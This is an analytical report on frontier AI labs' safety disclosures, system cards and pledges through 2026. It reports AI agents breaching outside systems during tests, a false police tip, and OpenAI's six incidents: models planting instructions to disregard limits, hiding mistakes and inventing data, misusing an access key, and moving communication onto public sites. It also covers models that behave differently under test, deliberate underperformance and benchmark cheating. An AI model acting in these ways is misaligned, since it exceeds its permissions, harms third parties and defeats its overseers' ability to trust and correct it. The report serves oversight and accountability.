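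Anthropic also announced the three breaches itself, after reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the announcement to 30 July and the earliest test to April. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, so the Hugging Face attack may have prompted the review. If so, Anthropic might have taken even longer to find the breaches without it.

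### Do the labs' explanations hold up?

Anadolu Agency reports that Anthropic's three breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic says Claude had searched the internet from within, or while interacting with, a third party's evaluation environment. The faulty set-up explains how a model reached real systems when it should have been attacking imitations. The third party may share the blame, but Anthropic is still responsible, because it chose to run its models there and checking that a hacking test is sealed off is part of running one.

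The false police tip had a different cause. Anthropic gave Claude internet access and had it invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen live websites, so Claude didn't need to escape from anything. Anthropic told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't prohibit filling in forms. Forms are common on websites, so Anthropic should have foreseen that Claude would submit one. It could have blocked submissions or used copies of the sites.

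OpenAI replied to California that every major lab has identified the same problem, and this claim has some support. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, have also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. The underlying behaviour is therefore unlikely to come from one company's mistake.

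But this defence can also count against a lab. If every lab knows that agents sometimes leave their test environments, every lab has a reason to watch for it and to stop testing when it happens. The defence also covers only the agents' behaviour. It doesn't explain why people at OpenAI decided to restart the tests on 7 July and to keep quiet about the wiki.

### OpenAI's new rules for reporting misbehaviour

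The day after the researchers published their findings about the wiki, OpenAI promised to set rules for disclosing such incidents. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to do so. OpenAI published the rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

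Any OpenAI employee can now flag a possible incident. Safety and alignment staff investigate it and decide whether to publish a report, which they can do before OpenAI has fixed the behaviour. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, but sets no deadline for complex ones.

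OpenAI released six reports with the framework:

1. An unreleased model slipped unauthorised instructions into the summaries it used to continue its own work, some of which told it to disregard its limits. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
2. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
3. A model looking up earnings figures for a California county used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures and made them up.
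4. A model that had correctly answered a question about lakes put its own file online so that it could cite it as a source.
5. Research models used a software repository as a message board.
6. Agents that were supposed to share only local files exchanged them through a public website.

Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, notes that all six cases come from training runs or unreleased research models. She also quotes OpenAI's warning that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This is unusually frank for a company that sells AI models, and it makes the reports hard to dismiss as an attempt to downplay the problem.

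None of the six cases came close to meeting the new targets, if measured from the date OpenAI discovered them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 9 August as the discovery date of the most recent case, which OpenAI published 38 days (27 business days) later. The targets didn't exist yet, so OpenAI broke no promise, but it will have to publish much faster to meet them. Anthropic took nine business days to publish the false police tip case, which would meet OpenAI's target for a minor investigation but miss the one for a simple case.

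The weakest part of the framework is its treatment of serious incidents. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track for large investigations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). That track has no deadline. Complicated investigations take time, but a lab can announce the basic facts long before it understands the causes, as OpenAI did on 21 July. A deadline for a short first notice would fix this without rushing the investigation.

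OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. It warned that the first six are neither a complete list nor representative of how severe such incidents can be, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Readers therefore can't use them to estimate how often or how badly OpenAI's models misbehave.

### Do the most open labs look worst?

The number of containment failures a lab reports depends on how many it has, what share it notices and what share of those it publishes. If lab A has 100 failures in a year, notices 80% of them and publishes half of those, it reports 40. If lab B has 300, notices 20% and publishes a tenth of those, it reports 6. Lab A would then look almost seven times as bad as lab B, although it had a third as many failures.

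Labs can also count incidents differently. One may include every agent that reached a forbidden website, while another includes only those that broke into something. A lab that runs ten times as many tests also has more chances for something to go wrong. So the 80 incidents that California's attorney general counts at OpenAI don't show that it is many times worse than Anthropic, whose best-known cases are the three breaches and the police tip.

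It would be fairer to compare labs by how outsiders learned of each failure. If outsiders keep finding failures that a lab knew about and hadn't disclosed, the lab's own list is probably incomplete. OpenAI does poorly on this measure because of the wiki. Anthropic does better, since it found and announced its own cases, but there are few of them and journalists have probably looked harder at OpenAI since July.

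Disclosing a failure should not excuse a lab from blame for it. The public knows about the on-call team's decision of 27 June only because OpenAI disclosed it, so OpenAI deserves credit for the disclosure as well as criticism for the decision. But if critics rank labs only by how many failures they admit, labs will have less reason to look for failures or invite investigators in, as METR worried. Evaluators embedded in every lab could at least count failures by the same standard.

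## What do labs leave out of their safety reports?

In a system card, a lab makes a claim about the future, usually that a model is safe enough to release. Readers have to take much of that claim on trust because most testing happens inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations, or evals, that someone built. It adds that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already warned that many test suites were limited indicators of safety.

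### What makes a safety claim checkable

Suppose a lab announces that its new chatbot is safer because it helps with harmful requests half as often as the old one. To check this, a reader needs to know five things:

1. Which version the lab tested, when, and with which safeguards switched on.
2. What the lab asked the model, and who or what judged the answers.
3. What result would have counted as a failure, and whether the lab decided this before it saw the results.
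4. The result itself, with the number of test cases and the margin of error.
5. Who outside the company checked the work, and what they were allowed to see.

The choice of method can change the conclusion. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warned in a November post that rearranging the answer options can shift a test's results. The company also criticised refusal rates, which many labs use to measure safety. A model that refused every conversation about suicide would get a perfect refusal score while failing people who needed help. A single-message test would miss a model that handles the first message well but gives way by the fifth.

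Labs often use another AI model to judge a chatbot's answers, and the judge's mistakes can greatly distort the measured failure rate. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of requests, and the AI judge catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers. The lab will measure a failure rate of about 2.8% (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02), and about seven in ten of the "failures" will be harmless. If the judge instead missed half of the harmful answers and never flagged a harmless one, the measured rate would be 0.5%. Anthropic therefore recommends checking AI judges against human experts.

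Small samples can also make chance look like improvement. If the lab sends 200 requests to each chatbot, and the old one helps with four and the new one with two, the failure rate falls from 2% to 1%. But that difference of one percentage point has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it could easily be luck. The lab would need to send each chatbot about 1,200 requests for a difference of that size to be twice its standard error.

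The pass mark matters because someone who wants to launch a model can find almost any result reassuring. If a model scores 60% on a test of biological knowledge, the lab can say it still gets many answers wrong. If the next model scores 80%, the lab can say knowledge isn't the same as laboratory skill. Both statements may be true, but unless the lab said in advance what score would worry it, readers can't tell whether any score would have stopped the release.

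Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of any safety result what the researchers measured and what claims that measurement supports. With little effort, a lab could make both questions much easier to answer. The checklist in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) has spaces for the size of the test set, the date, whether a human or an AI judged the answers, and, if it was an AI, which one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites STREAM, a more specialised 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

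The value of an outside check also depends on when it happens. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. A rival has the expertise to find faults and little reason to hide them. But the models were already on the market, so the tests couldn't have stopped a bad release.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late system card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no system card at the time. Fortune (2025) pointed out on 9 April that Google had promised such reports when it signed the White House commitments.

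Google published a short model card almost a month after the launch, according to PauseAI, a campaign group. On 28 April it added a 17-page document, which TIME describes. Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. It said outsiders had tested the model but didn't name them.

In August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul (Fortune, 2025). They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and complained that Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company was fulfilling its commitments, that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

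That reply doesn't mention when the institute received the model. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and with outside groups such as Apollo Research and Dreadnode, but that the institute received it only after the March release. People could therefore use the model before the institute had a chance to warn them about a problem, though Google could argue that the March version was a preview and that testing it was still part of development.

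The White House text sets no deadline, so a late report is weaker evidence of a broken promise than a missing report. The delay still mattered to anyone choosing a model in those first weeks, because Google had published benchmark scores but no safety results. They also couldn't tell whether Google had finished testing before launch and was slow to write up the results, or was still testing while people used the model.

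### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A single late card could be an oversight. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked more broadly in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scoring 13 AI companies on whether they had disclosed each of 100 facts, such as how much computing power they used in training or whether they tested for risks before release. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

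The average final score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't comparable. Wan and colleagues made many of the criteria stricter, kept only nine indicators the same, and added 55 new ones. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the apparent drop.

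Some companies stopped disclosing information they had once shared. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used in training. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic was among the companies that did not, so the researchers compiled its report from public sources. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

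For the five labs, the most relevant indicators are the five about risks and the five about safeguards built into the model.

| Lab | Model scored | Change in total score since 2024 | Risk indicators met | Safeguard indicators met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | −5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | −14 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | −6 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | −29 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
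| xAI | Grok 3 | First scored in 2025 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The changes in total score partly reflect stricter criteria, so the risk and safeguard scores are a better guide. Meta's total fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI. Meta met none of the safeguard indicators, even though anyone can download Llama 4 and run it without Meta's supervision.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four, including OpenAI and Anthropic, tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest the gap has a commercial reason, since a good capability score helps sell a model and a report on its risks may help someone sue. Only IBM published enough code and prompts for an outsider to repeat its risk tests.

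IBM scored 95 overall, which suggests that companies could disclose much more. But IBM is an imperfect comparison for the frontier labs. It estimates that its model cost about $10 million to build, so it probably has fewer dangerous details and valuable secrets to protect. The index also measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score well by carefully documenting a dangerous model.

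### What Anthropic reveals about Claude Mythos 5.2

Even a lab that publishes a lot can leave out the fact readers most need. Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult scientific tasks. One task involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria.

The results, which thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, do not help Anthropic's case for releasing the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without it. The equivalent estimate for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task said that they could not have finished it in 16 hours without the model. Anthropic also admits that the model shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the originality of a minor variation on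 existing work.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next threshold for biological risk. No team's report had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports that conclusion. Thezvi agrees with it, but asks what score would have crossed the threshold. If a 4 would have been enough, the model came close, but if it would have taken a 9, Anthropic could release several models more dangerous than this one before one reached the threshold.

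The time savings also depend on estimates of what people could have done without the model. A comparison group working without it would have given better evidence. Epoch AI found similar limits in earlier tests of biological risk, which often didn't measure practical obstacles such as physical laboratory work. It concluded that the tests provided no strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons, but it thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter safeguards. Caution is sensible when tests are this limited, because they usually can't rule out danger either.

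Anthropic has also updated its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (August 2026). A lab may have good reason to revise a threshold as it learns more, but readers should be able to compare the old and new wording and see whether the lab had already tested a model that would have crossed the old threshold.

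Thezvi also disputes the card's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. That estimate was for a newer internal model, so it doesn't directly refute Anthropic's conclusion. Thezvi argues that the two models are similar enough to make Anthropic's confidence unjustified. An outsider would need the same measurement for Mythos 5.2 to settle the dispute.

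Anthropic's evidence on this question was also thin earlier in the year. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that most of the company's tests of how well a model could work alone had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that the model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. Even if all 16 had agreed, as many as one in six of their colleagues might have disagreed, by the usual statistical standard. The respondents were also judging their own employer's product, though they know better than most outsiders what the model can do.

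Anthropic does correct its documents openly. Anthropic (2026) lists dated changes to the Opus 4.6 system card, including a benchmark score that it lowered from 53.1% to 53.0% after finding three more cases in which the model cheated. Anthropic made a more important correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing it, the company clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Readers of the first version could have thought the monitoring was much better tested than it was. By contrast, OpenAI's September edits to Astra's scores became known only because a journalist compared archived copies.

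A lab can disclose a problem without fixing it. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both behaviours in earlier system cards. This is to its credit, but it also means the company ran these tests knowing that its models could behave this way.

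### What OpenAI reveals about GPT-6.2

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-6.2 cover many of the failures that embarrassed the company in the summer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether agents get around restrictions, attack systems outside their task, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions, or obey unauthorised requests from other agents. Reporting on these behaviours lets critics see whether OpenAI's models are improving.

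OpenAI also admits that its models may recognise a test and change their behaviour. It found that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about how they are being tested, obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. OpenAI had expected the opposite. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

So the tests may be good for ranking models but poor for predicting how often a model will misbehave in real use. If model A breaks a rule in 2% of tests and model B in 6%, A is probably the safer choice, but it could break the rule in more or less than 2% of customers' tasks. Outsiders can't easily repeat OpenAI's comparison, because only OpenAI has the records of real use.

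A test could also understate a model's dangerous abilities. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned a model could deliberately do badly on such a test, perhaps to improve its chances of release. Redwood Research argues that even the best current assessments of a model's alignment give limited support to claims of low risk. Its researcher Alex Mallen told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the settings tested. Publishing every detail of a lab's method won't solve this problem, but it will let readers judge how closely the test resembled real use.

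### Good reasons to withhold, and convenient ones

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all of its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is sound in some cases. The Government Accountability Office, which doesn't sell AI models, also withheld the prompts that got past the chatbots' safeguards. Labs also have good reason to protect customers' conversations and keep test questions secret.

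Commercial secrecy is harder to judge because almost any unwelcome fact can be commercially sensitive. To assess an omission, a reader can ask whether publishing the missing fact would help an attacker or a competitor.

| Missing information | Is there a good reason to withhold it? | What the lab could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers about weapons | Yes, they could help an attacker | The number of prompts, the topics and the scores |
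| Test questions | Often, because future models could train on them | A few examples it no longer uses |
| Computing power and training methods | Sometimes, because rivals could copy them | A rough range, with the details shown to an evaluator |
| Records of customers' use | Yes, for privacy | Totals that an outsider has checked |
| Number of test cases and margin of error | Hardly ever | The figures |
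| Pass mark | Rarely | The mark and the date the lab set it |
| Names of outside testers | Only if the testers need confidentiality | The names, and when each received the model |

By this standard, OpenAI had no obvious safety reason to omit the number of questions in Astra's hallucination test from its system card. Anthropic faced a similar complaint when it announced Mythos Preview and kept the model from the public because of its hacking ability. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate, meaning how often the model reported security flaws that weren't real. She also wanted a comparison with existing security tools. Withholding the flaws protected people who used the affected software, but it's hard to see how publishing an error rate would have helped hackers.

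In *Claude Mythos*, Thezvi believed Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities, partly because large security companies were working with it and would have noticed if the claims were false. That is a reasonable reason to trust them, but those companies could check the hacking claims far more easily than Anthropic's other safety claims.

Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies had described how they protect their model weights, even though security would have been an obvious excuse for saying nothing. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, but both had cited security as a reason for silence on other indicators. If several competitors publish a fact without being harmed by it, a lab that withholds the same fact should explain why its case is different.

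When information must stay private, a lab can show the full report to an outsider who is free to say whether the missing parts change the conclusion. Anthropic did this with its report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. METR received an unredacted copy and found, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its results.

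Labs use outsiders less when deciding which dangers to test for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 25% for outside validation of its risk models (its accounts of how an AI system could lead to severe harm) because an internal group approves them. An outside evaluator who sees every test result may still miss a danger that the lab didn't think to test for.

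## Have labs kept their safety promises?

Outsiders have trouble checking whether labs kept their safety promises because many of the promises are vague, most of the evidence is inside the companies, and some labs have rewritten a promise before they had to keep it. This should still be easier than checking whether a model is safe, since the promises are public and an outsider only has to find out what the lab did.

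### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company uses outsiders to red-team its models. They answered each question for all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. (Nine more had joined the original seven. xAI had not.)

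| Company | Questions passed, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% |
| Average of all 16 | 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple (lowest) | 4 | 13.3% |

Wang and colleagues passed a company on a question only if the company itself had published evidence by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. A fail therefore means that the company had not shown it kept the promise, though it may have done so. The exception is the commitment to report publicly on each model, because publishing nothing comes close to breaking it. OpenAI, the top scorer, failed two of the seven questions on that commitment: whether it reported its main model's limitations and whether it reported the model's appropriate uses. All 16 companies did report what their models could do.

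In other ways the scoring was generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta passed the question on protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers point out that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

Some of the commitments were so loosely worded that the scorers struggled to apply them. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. With wording this open to interpretation, a company can easily find a reading that it has satisfied.

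Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16, including Meta, scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two of the three questions on this commitment, and Google and Amazon, which scored lower but above zero, must have passed one each. That makes 8 passes out of 48, or 16.7%. Some of the zeros reflect a promise poorly suited to its signatories, several of which hardly develop models of their own. Other companies may have scored zero because they sensibly keep details of their security secret.

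Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every risk on the White House list. Google was one of only two companies to show that it had given its trust and safety staff real authority. However, the evidence stops three months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, so Google's 76.7% does not reflect that release, which drew the most criticism.

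### Frameworks after Seoul

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until the French summit in February 2025 to publish a safety framework. By March, according to METR's list, all five labs had published one, although xAI's was a draft and OpenAI's still had "beta" in its title.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, said that most of the sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component" of their promises. This probably means that each fell short on at least one component, not on all of them, since Meta and xAI both had a framework by March.

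More recent evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. They considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades predate the attack on Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute's summary gives these grades for the five labs:

| Lab | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
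|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C− | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | D |

Small changes in these grades mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points. If all reviewers and areas count equally, OpenAI would have kept its C+ had three reviewers each raised one of their grades by a single step. xAI's fall is more substantial, at least 0.35 points.

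The index also comes from an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of not following its own framework. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much any one reviewer affected the average.

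More importantly, the grades measure how safe the panel thinks a company's practices are, so a lab that promised little and kept its promises would still get a poor grade. The panel's comments on the labs' written policies are more useful here, because readers can check them against the policies.

The Future of Life Institute criticizes xAI most harshly, saying that nothing in the company's procedures connects a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about releasing a model. In Seoul, xAI promised to set thresholds and to say how it would keep risks below them. If the institute is right, xAI's published framework lacks the step needed to make those thresholds effective.

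Google's record is mixed. It has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. But the institute could not determine who at Google, other than its executives, has the power to stop a release.

### OpenAI's 20% for superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Shapira's column that month, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, quotes the team's aim of solving the core technical problems "in four years" and reports that OpenAI would give it 20% of its computing power. (The Florida Attorney General's complaint wrongly dates the pledge to 2022.) OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

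About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that its total budget never came close to the 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The Florida complaint puts the real figure at 1–2%, and quotes a researcher who said that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

Both details in the complaint come from the *New Yorker* investigation of Altman. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi found that article mostly fair but thought it sometimes framed events to look suspicious. The *New Yorker*'s reporters and Fortune's may have spoken to some of the same people, so the two accounts may not be independent.

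OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Suppose it had 100 units of computing power at that point and 300 a year later. A promise of 20 units every year would be about 7% of the new total. A promise of 20 units spread evenly over the four years would be 5 units a year, or less than 2%. On the reading most favorable to OpenAI, 1–2% might be close to what it promised.

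That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. Fortune's sources knew the team's work and still thought its budget was far below the promised amount. OpenAI also disbanded the team with more than three of the four years left, so the team cannot have received the rest. The company may have moved the computing power to other alignment research, and it could show this by publishing how much it spent on such research each year.

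The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes Altman on why his commitments change in general. He said that some people want a leader who never changes his mind, but that in AI "things change extremely quickly". That would be a reason to withdraw the pledge openly, but according to Fortune, the researchers found out that they weren't getting the computing power when their requests failed. Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024 and publicly complained about the company's priorities. OpenAI probably broke this promise, though the evidence depends heavily on anonymous sources.

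### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

Until 2026, a lab that broke its own safety framework risked only embarrassment. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, requires major AI companies to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks. (The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.) It also bans misleading statements about compliance.

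The first allegation came within weeks and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company believed it had finally pulled ahead in coding, one of the industry's most closely watched races. The model was also the first that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

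*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that the model's High cyber risk rating required. These safeguards are supposed to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

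So the dispute is about whether the framework sets one condition or two.

| | High cyber risk | Long-range autonomy | Safeguards needed on the Midas Project's reading | Safeguards needed on OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Yes | No, according to OpenAI | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal model, July | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. The concession weakens its position, since OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it before the launch. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, did not find the wording ambiguous. Courts often read an unclear contract against the side that drafted it. But when a government seeks a penalty, they are more inclined to read unclear wording in favor of the accused, so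 the ambiguity might protect OpenAI under SB 53.

Even on OpenAI's reading, its defence depends on how much long-range autonomy its model had, which the company admits it has no definitive way to measure. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, which the Future of Life Institute says OpenAI's leaders can overrule. The Midas Project replies that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped the rankings for completing tasks alone. That is some evidence against OpenAI's defence, but a model can rank first and still fall short of a fixed threshold.

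The claim that OpenAI broke SB 53 remains an allegation by the Midas Project, a campaign group. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it at any time, provided it follows the plan and is honest about it.

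The Hugging Face attack made OpenAI's February defence much harder to repeat. The agents worked on their own for days, which looks like long-range autonomy in any ordinary sense. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Johnston asking, "where are the safeguards now".

The July case seems stronger than the February one that first attracted attention. OpenAI might answer that the safeguards are for large-scale use of a model inside the company, and that a test doesn't count as use. But this test involved tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI has admitted that it monitored research runs less closely than its staff's coding agents.

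### The promise to halt at "Critical"

The Preparedness Framework has a level above High, called "Critical". If a model reaches it, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" that fit that level of danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out an entirely new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

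Several experts told Nolan that the models behind the Hugging Face attack appeared to have crossed this line. Johnston agreed, based on a plain reading of the framework, but pointed out a loophole. The framework refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the agents might not have shown that they could find the most severe kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models were Critical, it did not answer directly and said it was conducting a thorough review.

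Calvin said the framework requires OpenAI to implement the safeguards before development continues. The passage Nolan quotes only requires OpenAI to specify a standard for Critical safeguards, so the company could do that and resume work before meeting the standard.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July, five days after it learned of the model's role in the attack. The framework would have required roughly the same response for a Critical model, but OpenAI did not concede that the model was Critical.

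### Pauses that cost something

OpenAI later made larger sacrifices. It paused some frontier training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, its account of the preparations for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later, with the most powerful hacking abilities open only to a small group.

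Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Associated Press reported that it would resume only when confident that extra safeguards were in place. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped external cyber evaluations after its models broke into outside systems.

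These decisions were costly because rivals kept selling, and they count against the view that labs never let safety delay a product. The most impressive was OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over a problem found in its own tests, before any customer could have complained.

It is less clear whether the Astra pause fulfilled the promise about Critical models. Within a week, OpenAI restarted its big training run, announced the Critical rating, and then released the model. That order is consistent with the framework if OpenAI had already specified suitable standards. But OpenAI both wrote the standards and judged whether it had met them, so outsiders have to take its word that it complied.

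The timing of the pauses also makes them weaker evidence of how the labs usually behave. After July, OpenAI and Anthropic were under intense public scrutiny, and another escape could have harmed them more than losing a few weeks of training. A pause made when nobody outside the lab knew there was a problem would be stronger evidence of good faith. Labs may have paused in this way without announcing it, in which case they would get no credit.

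### Rewriting the pledge to pause

While OpenAI was preparing to test its promise in practice, labs were weakening their written promises. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous level. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the labs retreated before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

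In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change attracted particular attention because Anthropic had built its reputation on caution. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse it.

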